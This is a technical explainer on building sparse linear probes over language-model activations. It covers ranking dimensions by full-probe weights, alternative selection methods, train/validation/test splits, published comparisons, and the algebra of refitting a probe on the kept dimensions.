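# Sparse linear probes: selecting dimensions with a full probe and refitting on validation data

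## What a sparse probe is and how one is built

A linear probe is a small classifier that interpretability researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether the activations predict some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb. A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only a few of the numbers in the activation vector.

A common way to build a sparse probe is to train a classifier on every dimension, rank the dimensions by the size of their weights, then train a new classifier on the top-ranked dimensions. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) described this method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, where they worked on recurrent translation and language models, which transformers have since displaced. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied a version of it to transformers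 with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) replicates their set-up.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These activations form a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, called dimensions.

What counts as a dimension depends on where in the network the researcher reads activations. One place in a transformer is the residual stream, a running sum that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Another is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which multiplies each token's vector by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for a dimension taken just after that nonlinearity, while Dalvi and colleagues use it for any dimension.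 The vectors are long in both places. Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers.

A feature, in their usage, is a property of the input that most people would recognise. The text is in French, say, or the token belongs to Python code. To probe for it, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records $x$ for each one, and fits

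$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the feature is present, $w$ holds one weight per dimension and $b$ is a constant offset. The sum $w \cdot x + b$ can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the network stays frozen. A probe that can use all $d$ dimensions is called a full probe.

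A full probe can have more weights than there are labelled examples, and it will then happily fit noise. A penalty on the weights restrains it. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares, which shrinks all the weights but rarely zeroes any. When several dimensions carry the same signal, L1 tends to keep one of them and L2 shares the weight among them. The elastic net uses both at once:

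$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_i \log P_w(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected some properties to sit in single dimensions and others in correlated groups. They tried a grid of values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on English part-of-speech tagging and settled on 0.00001 for both. That cost them little: 93.40% accuracy, against 94.01% with no penalty at all.

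### Why restrict the probe to k dimensions

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ non-zero weights. Its output does not depend on the remaining dimensions. With $k = 1$, the probe amounts to a threshold on one number.

One reason to use a sparse probe is to locate a feature within a layer. An accurate full probe shows that the layer carries the feature somewhere among its thousands of dimensions, whereas an equally accurate 1-sparse probe identifies a single dimension. This helps only if single dimensions are meaningful units, which is why Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on MLP neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the network's computation depends on those particular coordinates. In the residual stream, one could rotate the axes and expect the model to function the same, so there is no strong reason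 for features to line up with them.

The other reason is to limit what the probe can learn by itself. In an extreme case described by Gurnee and colleagues, the "probe" is GPT-3, trained only on token embeddings. It could detect almost any feature, so its success would not be evidence that the network under study represents that feature. Linear probes are much weaker, but they can still combine features. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a linear probe on the sum of the two can appear to have found a "red triangle" feature that the model never computed. A probe with fewer weights has less room to combine features this way or to memorise accidental correlations.

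Selectivity, a measure of the memorising problem, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task in which each word gets a random label, so that the probe can do well only by memorising. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used it to compare a linear probe with one that models the activations as Gaussian. The Gaussian probe was generally more accurate, but it was less selective beyond a certain number of dimensions, so part of its advantage came from memorising word-label pairs.

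### Two things that are not sparse weights

Sparsity in a sparse probe is a property of $w$. It is easily confused with sparsity in $x$, partly because the two often appear in the same experiment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of units, called latents, only a few of which are active on any one input. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with four times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, and allowed 64 to be active at a time. They write this as $k = 64$, which is standard notation for that type of SAE but easy to confuse with a probe's $k$. The SAE's $k$ counts the latents active on one input, which may differ on the next, whereas a probe's $k$ counts nonzero weights, which apply to the same dimensions on every input.

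A full probe on SAE latents has dense weights on sparse activations, but the weights can be sparse too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) keeps the latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes and fits an L1-penalised probe on those alone. It uses 16 latents for a probe that is easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects latents by the same rule. The choice of penalty may matter less than one would guess. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses L1 on latents and L2 on raw activations, and reports that varying the penalty made no observed difference to performance.

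The other lookalike is a low-dimensional projection. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and a researcher can fit a probe on the first $k$ of those. *State of Mind* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, does this with a latent state of 2,048 dimensions. Twelve components recover half of the full probe's score on two of the tests, and 90% takes 96 components on one test and 128 on the other. That is a large reduction, but each component is itself a weighted sum over all 2,048 dimensions. Write the components as $u_1, \dots, u_k$ and the probe's weights on them as $v_1, \dots, v_k$. Then

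$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \,(u_j \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j u_j\Big) \cdot x$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe, whose weight vector generally has no zeros. The experiment locates the information in a subspace of about a hundred directions but does not give a list of coordinates.

### The search for the best subset

Given $d$ dimensions, which $k$ of them make the best probe? The obvious method is to try every subset. The multilingual BERT model that Antverg and Belinkov studied has vectors with $d = 768$. For $k = 1$ that means 768 probes and for $k = 2$ it means 294,528, both within reach. For $k = 10$ the number of subsets is

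$$\binom{768}{10} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{22}$$

A computer that fitted a million probes a second would need nearly 600 million years.

Better search algorithms help only to a limited extent, because finding the best subset of dimensions is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Much of the difficulty comes from overlap between dimensions. The best pair may not include the best single dimension, because two strong dimensions can carry the same signal while two weaker ones complement each other.

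Gurnee and colleagues used an exact method for small $k$, a cutting-plane algorithm that can prove its answer optimal. To make it practical, they first used a quick rule to narrow each layer to 50 candidate neurons. They also limited each problem to 60 seconds, which runs with larger $k$ often reached. Most work instead uses a heuristic that scores each dimension and keeps the top $k$. The weights of a full probe can provide these scores and require only a single fit.

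The size of the search also weakens the argument about limited capacity. A 10-sparse probe has only ten weights and an offset, but building it involves using the labels to pick one subset out of $10^{22}$, and that choice can fit quirks of the data just as the weights can. The recipe therefore strictly specifies which examples to use for each step.

### The recipe

The labelled examples go into three separate sets before anything else happens. In outline:

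1. Fit a full probe on the training set, after rescaling each dimension with the training set's own mean and spread.
2. Rank the dimensions, most simply by the absolute value of their weights in the full probe.
3. Choose $k$ on the validation set. For each candidate value, fit a probe on the top $k$ dimensions and see how well it predicts the validation labels.
4. Refit: estimate new weights for the $k$ kept dimensions alone.
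5. Score the finished probe once on the test set, and report that number.

Steps 3 and 4 overlap because comparing values of $k$ already requires refitting a probe for each. For example, *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE latents that match a visual concept, uses binary search to find the smallest $k$, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the full probe's accuracy on held-out data. The search assumes that accuracy never falls as $k$ grows, so the method logs every value it tries so that this assumption can be checked.

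The training set is for fitting weights. The validation set is for choosing between fitted probes, which may differ in the value of $k$, the strength of the penalty or the layer probed. The test set estimates how well the finished probe will do on new examples, which it can do only if it has influenced none of the earlier steps. Examples in different sets should also be unrelated. *ESSI* uses patches cut from images and splits the data by image, so all patches from one image are in the same set.

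Steps 3 and 5 both need a score. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, and it flatters a probe when the feature is rare. In the programming-language data of Gurnee and colleagues about 11% of examples are positive, so a probe that always answers "no" would be right about 89% of the time. The F1 score exposes this. It combines precision (the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds):

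$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The probe that always predicts "no" has an F1 of zero because it finds no positives. Both scores depend on the probability threshold for predicting "yes", but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, and chance level is 0.5.

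### Which data the published pipelines use

Real pipelines depart from the outline in various places. *SPARC* (2025) follows it closely for the case $k = 1$. It divides its data 70/15/15, shortlists 20 latents, trains a one-dimensional probe on each, picks the one with the lowest validation loss and reports that probe's result on the test set. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) fixes $k$ at 1 or 5 in advance. It selects dimensions and fits its five-dimension probe on the training split, then scores on a separate evaluation split. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes $k$ on the test splits of its training tasks. This is not a mistake, because the tasks on which it reports results played no part in the tuning.

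*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) instead uses validation data to test latents individually. It takes the 500 latents with the largest positive coefficients in a full probe and checks whether each one's F1 exceeds a baseline based on how common the concept is.

Pipelines also differ in which data they use for the refit. *Beyond SAEs* estimates the final weights on training data. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), which builds a full probe to detect unsafe behaviour by AI agents, chooses the layer and the penalty on validation folds inside a training pool and then refits on the whole pool, so the examples used for that choice also help set the weights. None of the pipelines above refits the kept dimensions on the validation set alone, and doing so is best regarded as a variant of step 4 rather than standard practice. Its appeal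 is that the validation examples were not used to rank the dimensions, although they lose some of that independence if they were also used to choose $k$.

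## Choosing dimensions from the weights of a full probe

A full probe computes a sum with one term, $w_j x_j$, for each dimension $j$. Ranking dimensions by absolute weight assumes that those with larger absolute weights affect the sum more. The ranking ignores sign because a dimension that counts strongly against a feature is as useful as one that counts strongly for it.

But weights depend on more than how informative a dimension is. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that weight rankings are sensitive to the variance of the dimensions, the correlations between them and the penalty. They did not test this, but small examples show it.

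### When a large weight means an important dimension

Suppose a probe gives some dimension a weight of 0.8, and a researcher then halves every value of that dimension. An unpenalised probe fitted on the new data will make the same predictions with a weight of 1.6, since $1.6 \times x/2 = 0.8x$. The dimension carries the same information, but it may now rank hundreds of places higher.

One remedy is to rank dimensions by $|w_j| s_j$, where $s_j$ is the dimension's standard deviation on the training set. This product measures how much $w_j x_j$ varies across examples, and it does not depend on the dimension's units. The other remedy is to standardise each dimension before training the probe, by subtracting its mean and dividing by $s_j$, and then rank by absolute weight. Without a penalty, the two methods give the same ranking. With a penalty they can differ, because in raw units a dimension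 with small values needs a large weight, and the penalty shrinks large weights more. Standardising first is safer, because multiplying by $s_j$ afterwards cannot restore a weight that L1 has already set to zero.

Ranking dimensions by absolute weight times standard deviation can still undervalue a dimension that is usually inactive, which matters most for SAE latents. For example, a neuron that is 0 on 99% of examples and 5 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If its weight is 2, it adds 10 to the sum whenever it fires, which is enough to determine almost any prediction. But its score is only about 1.0, so it ranks below a dimension with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1.5.

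Correlated dimensions cause a different problem, because an L2 penalty splits a signal's weight among them. For example, a signal might get a weight of 1.0 if one dimension carried it, but two dimensions carry exact copies. Any weights $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$ produce the same predictions, so the penalty determines the split. The L2 penalty is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which equals 1.0 if one copy has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally. Each copy therefore gets a weight of about 0.5 (slightly more, because sharing reduces the penalty for using the signal). An independent dimension on the same scale with a weight of 0.6 would rank above both copies, so a 1-sparse probe built from this ranking would use the weaker signal. With ten copies, each would get a weight of about 0.1, so dimensions rank lower the more of them carry the same signal.

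If the independent dimension has a weight of 0.4 instead, the two copies rank first and second. A 2-sparse probe then selects both copies, which carry the same signal, and leaves out the independent dimension.

An L1 penalty does not dilute the weight like this, but the sum $|a| + |b|$ is 1.0 whether the weight is all on one copy or shared between them. The fitting algorithm may therefore keep either copy. Copies in real activations are rarely exact, so chance differences in the sample tend to determine which one is kept. The resulting sparse probe may well be accurate, but it does not show that the network stores the feature in dimension 12 and not in dimension 340. The elastic net adds an L2 penalty, and any amount of L2 favours the equal split. This makes the ranking more stable but halves the weights again.

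A dimension can also earn a large weight without carrying any information about the label. Let the signal $s$ be $+1$ when the feature is present and $-1$ when it is absent, with both equally common, and let $n$ be unrelated Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the network has two dimensions:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

A probe on $x_1$ alone is right about 63% of the time, and a probe on $x_2$ alone is right 50% of the time, which is chance. But $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so a probe on both is always right, and it gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign. Standardising keeps the weights nearly equal in size, because the two dimensions have similar spreads (about 3.2 and 3).

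The dimension $x_2$ is clearly important for accuracy, since the probe needs it to remove noise from $x_1$, but its large weight is misleading for someone who wants to know where the network represents the feature. A large weight means that a dimension is useful to this probe alongside all the other dimensions, and that may change once the selection removes most of them.

### Procedures that rank by weight

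Dalvi and colleagues probed for sets of labels such as parts of speech. Their full probe has a separate list of weights for each label, so they had to merge the lists into one ranking. They did this by weight mass, the share of a label's total absolute weight that a group of dimensions holds. If the absolute weights for "noun" are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the top dimension holds 50% of the mass and the top two hold 80%. The algorithm starts at a small percentage, takes just enough top dimensions from each label's list to reach it, and puts them at the head of the ranking. It then raises the percentage, appends any new dimensions, and repeats until it reaches 100%. For a probe with a single yes-or-no label, this reduces to sorting the dimensions by absolute weight.

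Weight mass also gives a rough idea of how widely a network spreads a property across its dimensions. In the translation models, a couple of dimensions held a quarter of the mass for the names of months, whereas it took several dozen to hold the same share for nouns, verbs and adjectives. These counts depend partly on the L2 penalty, because a stronger penalty spreads the weight over more dimensions even when the network is the same.

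Antverg and Belinkov found a flaw in the merging step. They say the algorithm gives every label the same number of places, so if one label has ten important dimensions and another has two, each gets five of the first ten places, and three of the second label's places go to unimportant dimensions. The problem looks less severe in the published pseudocode, where a label with concentrated weight reaches a given percentage with fewer dimensions. Still, in their early experiments, it worked better to simply average each dimension's absolute weight over all the labels and sort by the average.

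Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the weight-mass ranking to BERT and three other models of the time, with all of a model's layers joined into one vector. For BERT that makes 9,984 dimensions. They also automated the choice of penalties, which Dalvi and colleagues had made by hand. For each pair of values $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ they fitted a full probe and computed

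$$S = 0.5\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - 0.5\,(A_{\text{none}} - A_{\lambda})$$

Here $A_{\text{top}}$ is the probe's accuracy after zeroing everything except the top 20% of dimensions, and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ is the same for the bottom 20%. $A_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy of a probe with no penalty, and $A_{\lambda}$ is that of the penalised probe. The score is highest for penalties that widen the gap between $A_{\text{top}}$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ without reducing accuracy much. The two terms have equal weight, so a penalty that lowers accuracy by five points still raises the score if it widens the gap by more than five.

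With the penalties fixed, the rest of the procedure is a loop:

1. Fit a full probe and note its accuracy.
2. Rank the dimensions by weight mass.
3. Fit a new probe on the top-ranked dimensions alone.
4. If its accuracy is more than 0.5 percentage points below the full probe's, add another 1% of the dimensions and repeat step 3.

The loop stopped at 400 dimensions on part-of-speech tagging with BERT. Selectivity rose from 14.5 for the full probe to 31.7 for the small one, which suggests that the small probe relied less on memorising words.

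Durrani and colleagues tested the ranking by zeroing all but 20% of the dimensions and scoring the full probe without refitting it. On part-of-speech tagging with BERT, accuracy was 90.2% with the top 20%, 28.5% with a random 20% and 16.9% with the bottom 20%. On CCG supertagging, which labels each word with its syntactic role in the sentence, accuracy was 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%, so the ranking did little better than random selection. They attribute this to redundancy, because information about a complex task is spread over many dimensions and a random fifth of them holds much of it.

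This check is also lenient, because zeroing the dimensions a probe weights most heavily is bound to disturb that probe, whether or not other dimensions could replace them. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, reused the ranking and compared classifiers on the top and bottom 5% of dimensions. With BERT, the top 5% reached 96.0% on part-of-speech tagging and the bottom 5% reached 94.9%. Dimensions near the bottom of the ranking can evidently hold almost the same information as those near the top but be redundant in the full probe.

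The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking depends on the network. In XLNet, another of the models, the top dimensions scored 96.5% and the bottom ones 91.2%. After XLNet was fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering task, the scores were 94.7% and 10.3%. The bottom dimensions were almost useless for tagging in the fine-tuned model but nearly as good as the top ones in BERT, so a low weight by itself is weak evidence that a dimension lacks the feature.

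### Refitting while k shrinks

All of these procedures rank dimensions using one fit on all of them. Gurnee and colleagues proposed a variant, adaptive thresholding, that updates the ranking after each cut. It first narrows each layer to the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes, which removes half of each layer's neurons in the smallest Pythia model and fifteen out of sixteen in the largest. The method then fits a probe with an elastic-net penalty, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, and refits on those, repeating the last two steps with smaller and smaller values of $k$. Each refit yields a probe for that value of $k$, so a single pass covers the whole range.

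Refitting helps with duplicates. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.6 for the independent dimension and 0.5 for each copy, so sorting once and keeping one dimension selects the independent one. Adaptive thresholding with a schedule of three, two, one first drops one of the copies. The refit then gives the remaining copy the full weight of 1.0, so the next cut correctly removes the independent dimension. This works only if the schedule is gradual. A cut straight from three to one would discard both copies, and halving $k$ at every step could do the same to a larger group of near-copies.

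It helps less with noise cancellation. The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay almost equal while both remain, so the final cut to one dimension chooses almost at random between a weak predictor and a useless one. In practice the first filter would probably have removed $x_2$ already, because its average is the same in both classes, leaving the probe with $x_1$ and its 63%.

### Methods that skip the full probe

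The filter that Gurnee and colleagues use can also select dimensions on its own. For each dimension it computes $|\bar{x}_j^{+} - \bar{x}_j^{-}|$, where $\bar{x}_j^{+}$ is the dimension's average over the positive examples and $\bar{x}_j^{-}$ is its average over the negative ones. This requires one pass over the data and no fitting. Antverg and Belinkov introduced Probeless, a version for several labels that sums the differences over every pair of labels.

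The mean difference also depends on a dimension's units. Halving the dimension's values halves its mean difference but doubles its weight, so on raw activations, selecting by mean difference favours dimensions with large values, while selecting by weight favours those with small values. The related F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them.

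The mean difference scores each dimension separately, so a dimension's score does not fall when another dimension duplicates its signal. Both copies of a strong signal rank at the top, which is right for $k = 1$ but wasteful for $k = 2$. A dimension that only cancels noise scores zero. The method gives no guarantee about how well the chosen dimensions work together.

Mutual information also scores dimensions one at a time. It measures how much knowing a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and it can detect relationships that a difference in means would miss. For example, if a dimension is either strongly positive or strongly negative when the feature is present, and near zero otherwise, the class means may be identical while the mutual information is high. Detecting such a relationship is of limited use here, because a linear probe on that dimension can set only one threshold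 and would separate the classes badly. Mutual information is also slow to estimate for continuous activations, and the nearest-neighbour approximation that Gurnee and colleagues used took about a hundred times as long as the mean difference.

A greedy search accounts for how dimensions combine. It picks the best single dimension, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the probe until it has $k$. It skips a second copy of a signal already in the set because the copy adds nothing. The noise-cancelling $x_2$ looks useless at the first step but becomes valuable once $x_1$ is in the set. The search can still miss two dimensions that are informative only as a pair, because neither improves the probe on its own.

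The obstacle is cost. Choosing the first of 768 dimensions means fitting 768 probes, choosing the second means fitting 767 more, and choosing 50 takes 37,175 in all. (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, give 37,893, which is the total for 51 dimensions.)

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a way to do this with a single fit. They model the activation vectors for each label value $v$ as a multivariate Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. To get the Gaussian for any subset $C$ of the dimensions, one simply picks out the matching entries of $\mu_v$ and the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule turns these into a classifier:

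$$p(v \mid x_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(x_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(x_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Every subset of dimensions has a probe available without further training. The Gaussians were estimated on training data. Dimensions were then chosen greedily by the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct labels on validation data, and the test set was used only for the final score.

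The probe's weakness is that it assumes activations are Gaussian. For example, two dimensions in fastText, an older set of word vectors, together predict whether a Portuguese word is singular or plural. Their joint distribution is visibly not Gaussian, and the probe did not favour them. The researchers found the pair only by modelling the data with a different distribution. After a certain point, adding dimensions could also lower the estimated information, which should not happen with a correct model, since one can always ignore an extra dimension.

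Stańczak and colleagues removed the Gaussian assumption by training one probe on many random subsets of dimensions. At each training step they sample some dimensions, set the others to zero and update the weights, so that the finished probe works tolerably on any subset. A greedy search on validation data can then use that probe without refitting it. In their comparison, a search that refits the probe each time took several hours on a graphics processor, while the search with the shared probe took minutes or less. They describe the method of Dalvi and colleagues as the special case in which every training step uses all the dimensions. This suggests one reason why a full probe's weights may transfer poorly to a small subset.

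Of these methods, only optimal sparse probing, the exact search that Gurnee and colleagues used for small $k$, can prove that it has found the $k$-sparse linear classifier with the lowest training loss. The loss is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, plus an L2 penalty. The search uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which keeps a lower bound on the loss that any subset could achieve. The algorithm repeatedly selects the subset that looks best under the current bound, fits that subset exactly, and uses the result to tighten the bound. It stops when the bound meets the best loss found so far, because no other subset can then do better. Gurnee and colleagues then refit a logistic regression on the chosen neurons, as they do for every method.

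The proof of optimality applies only to the training loss under one particular penalty, which often has to be fairly strong for the search to finish quickly. It also covers only the 50 candidates kept by a filter on mean difference. These candidates still form about 537 million subsets of size eight, but the filter may exclude a neuron that helps only by cancelling noise.

### How the methods compare on language-model neurons

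Gurnee and colleagues tested six ways of choosing neurons on their Pythia models, for every $k$ from 1 to 8. The scores below are F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
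| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Full-probe weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.80 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.24 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.03 |

The original labels the row for full-probe weights "LR" without further explanation. This is most likely the L1-penalised full probe described in the same appendix. If so, the comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding and does not measure how much the repeated refitting helps.

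Excluding random choice, the best and worst methods differ by only 0.014 at $k = 1$ and 0.020 at $k = 8$. The mean-difference method does about as well as a search that takes 180 times as long, which Gurnee and colleagues call impressive for such a simple rule.

The differences are small but follow a pattern. Ranking by full-probe weights is the worst of the informed methods for choosing one neuron and the best for choosing eight. It overtakes the mean difference at $k = 3$ and optimal sparse probing at $k = 6$. This is roughly what we would expect from the duplication example. A full probe divides the weight of a strong, repeated signal among the neurons that carry it, so the best single neuron may not rank first. But it gives little weight to a neuron that adds nothing to the others, so its top eight should carry less overlapping information than the top eight by mean difference. The experiment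 did not test this explanation directly.

A heuristic beats the optimal search partly because runs cut off by the time limit returned solutions that were not proven optimal. The search also chose from 50 neurons, while the other methods chose from 1,024, and it minimised a training loss, whereas the table reports F1 on new data. Even at $k = 1$, where trying all 50 candidates is trivial, its F1 was 0.001 below that of the mean difference.

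The comparison probably makes the methods look more alike than they are, because every method started from neurons that had already passed the mean-difference filter. The filter may have removed neurons with a large weight or high mutual information but no difference in means, and even the random choice may have picked from a favourable pool.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding to cover a wide range of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time. They also suggest combining these methods, using a fast rule to find promising layers and neurons and an exact search to improve and verify the result. Based on their figures, a researcher who wants one neuron has no reason to fit a full probe.

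### Swapping classifiers and rankings

Gurnee and colleagues could compare selection methods fairly because they refitted the same kind of classifier for each method, which earlier work usually did not do. Dalvi and colleagues evaluated their ranking with a linear probe and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues evaluated theirs with a Gaussian one, so a difference in accuracy between the two methods could come from the chosen dimensions or from the classifier.

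Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier by testing each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They took one ranking from the weights of a linear probe (with their averaging rule), one from the greedy Gaussian search, and one from their own Probeless method, which ranks dimensions by difference in means. They also reversed each ranking and added a random order, for seven rankings in total. They gave each classifier the top $k$ dimensions of each ranking, for $k$ up to 150, to predict grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, across nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT.

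In almost half of the combinations, all three proper rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat all three reversed rankings, whichever classifier used them.

The remaining combinations split into two groups. In the first, which included most of the part-of-speech tasks, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate beyond a certain $k$ than the linear classifier with its own best ranking. Many part-of-speech labels cover small closed sets of words, such as pronouns, where the Gaussian classifier's tendency to memorise improves its accuracy.

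In the other group, few or none of the informative dimensions had a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy stalled or fell as it received more dimensions, sometimes to below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In this group, the linear classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian classifier did with the ranking from its own method.

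Because the rankings in these cases deliberately put the worst dimensions first, accuracy was measuring the classifier, not the ranking. A ranking's high score on its own probe is therefore not good evidence for the ranking. Comparing two rankings requires holding the classifier fixed and changing only the order of the dimensions, ideally repeating the comparison with other classifiers. When each method was tested on its own probe, as is usual, the Gaussian method was significantly better at 10 and 50 dimensions and the linear method at 150. It was impossible to tell from those results alone whether the dimensions or the classifiers were responsible for the differences.

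The rankings still have some value despite the result of the swap. Each classifier was significantly more accurate with any of the proper rankings than with a random order, and with a random order than with a reversed one. The rankings also agreed more than expected by chance. Three random selections of 100 dimensions out of 768 would share fewer than two on average, and the three methods' selections shared more than that in every combination. The linear weights and the difference in means usually overlapped most.

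With the classifier held fixed, weight ranking did worse for small sets of dimensions. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian method's ranking, and the ranking from its own weights became better only as the number of dimensions grew. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search is good at picking out a few informative dimensions but misses others, partly because it undervalues those without a Gaussian distribution. In the table from Gurnee and colleagues, full-probe weights are likewise behind at $k = 1$ and ahead by $k = 8$. The two studies used different models, tasks and rival methods, so the shared pattern is more convincing than either result alone.

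Gurnee and colleagues address this problem with optimal sparse probing. If an algorithm proves that no other set of $k$ neurons would give the classifier a lower loss, a poor result cannot be due to a poor choice of neurons. Any remaining error must come from the limits of a linear probe, the data, or the network not representing the feature in so few neurons.

This is a good answer, but the proof holds only for small $k$, among the 50 candidates, and when the run finishes in time. The chosen set also depends on the classifier. It is optimal for a linear classifier with a particular loss and penalty, and a Gaussian classifier might do best with different neurons. The method doesn't rank the neurons either, since the best set of three need not contain the best set of two. A researcher who wants to claim that certain neurons matter for a feature, and not just that they suit one probe, has reason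 to try them with a second classifier.

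## Refitting the probe on the kept dimensions

After selection, a truncated probe keeps the full probe's weights on the selected dimensions and sets the others to zero. A refitted probe has new weights, estimated using only the selected dimensions. Truncation requires no further fitting, but it usually gives a worse probe because the remaining weights work well only in combination with those it removes.

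The BERT results of Durrani and colleagues show how much refitting can matter. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the truncated probes from their ranking test and the refitted probes from their search for a minimal set.

| Task | Full probe | Truncated to top 20% | Refitted (share of dimensions kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.0 | 90.2 | 95.9 (4%) |
| Semantic tagging | 92.1 | 84.3 | 92.1 (4%) |
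| Syntactic chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 (10%) |
| CCG supertagging | 92.2 | 75.1 | 92.4 (15%) |

The refitted probes match the full probe partly by design, but they do so with fewer dimensions than the truncated probes had. The gap between truncated and refitted probes was even wider in ELMo, an older recurrent model, where truncating the part-of-speech probe to 20% of its dimensions lowered its score by 13 points, while refitting on 12% of them lowered it by 0.3. A low score from a truncated probe is therefore weak evidence that the kept dimensions lack the information.

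### What refitting does to the weights

For a probe fitted by least squares, the difference between the two has an exact formula. Suppose every dimension and the target $y$ have mean zero. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the dimensions and $c$ the list of their covariances with $y$. The full probe's weights solve $\Sigma w = c$. Now split the dimensions into a kept set $S$ and a removed set $R$. The rows of that equation that belong to $S$ are

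$$\Sigma_{SS}\, w_S + \Sigma_{SR}\, w_R = c_S$$

The refitted probe has only the kept dimensions, so its weights $b_S$ solve $\Sigma_{SS}\, b_S = c_S$. Both left-hand sides equal $c_S$, so we can set them equal and multiply by $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$:

$$b_S = w_S + \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\, \Sigma_{SR}\, w_R$$

The first term, $w_S$, is the truncated probe, and the second is the correction from refitting. Here $w_R$ contains the deleted weights, $\Sigma_{SR}$ contains the covariances between kept and removed dimensions, and $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ adjusts for overlap among the kept dimensions so that the same signal isn't counted twice. The product $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}$ contains the coefficients for predicting each removed dimension from the kept ones. In effect, the refitted probe replaces each removed dimension with its best linear prediction and gives that prediction the old weight. The same formula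 describes omitted-variable bias in econometrics.

If the kept dimensions are uncorrelated with the removed ones, the correction is zero and the two probes are the same. If a removed dimension is an exact copy of a kept one, refitting adds its whole weight to the kept dimension's weight.

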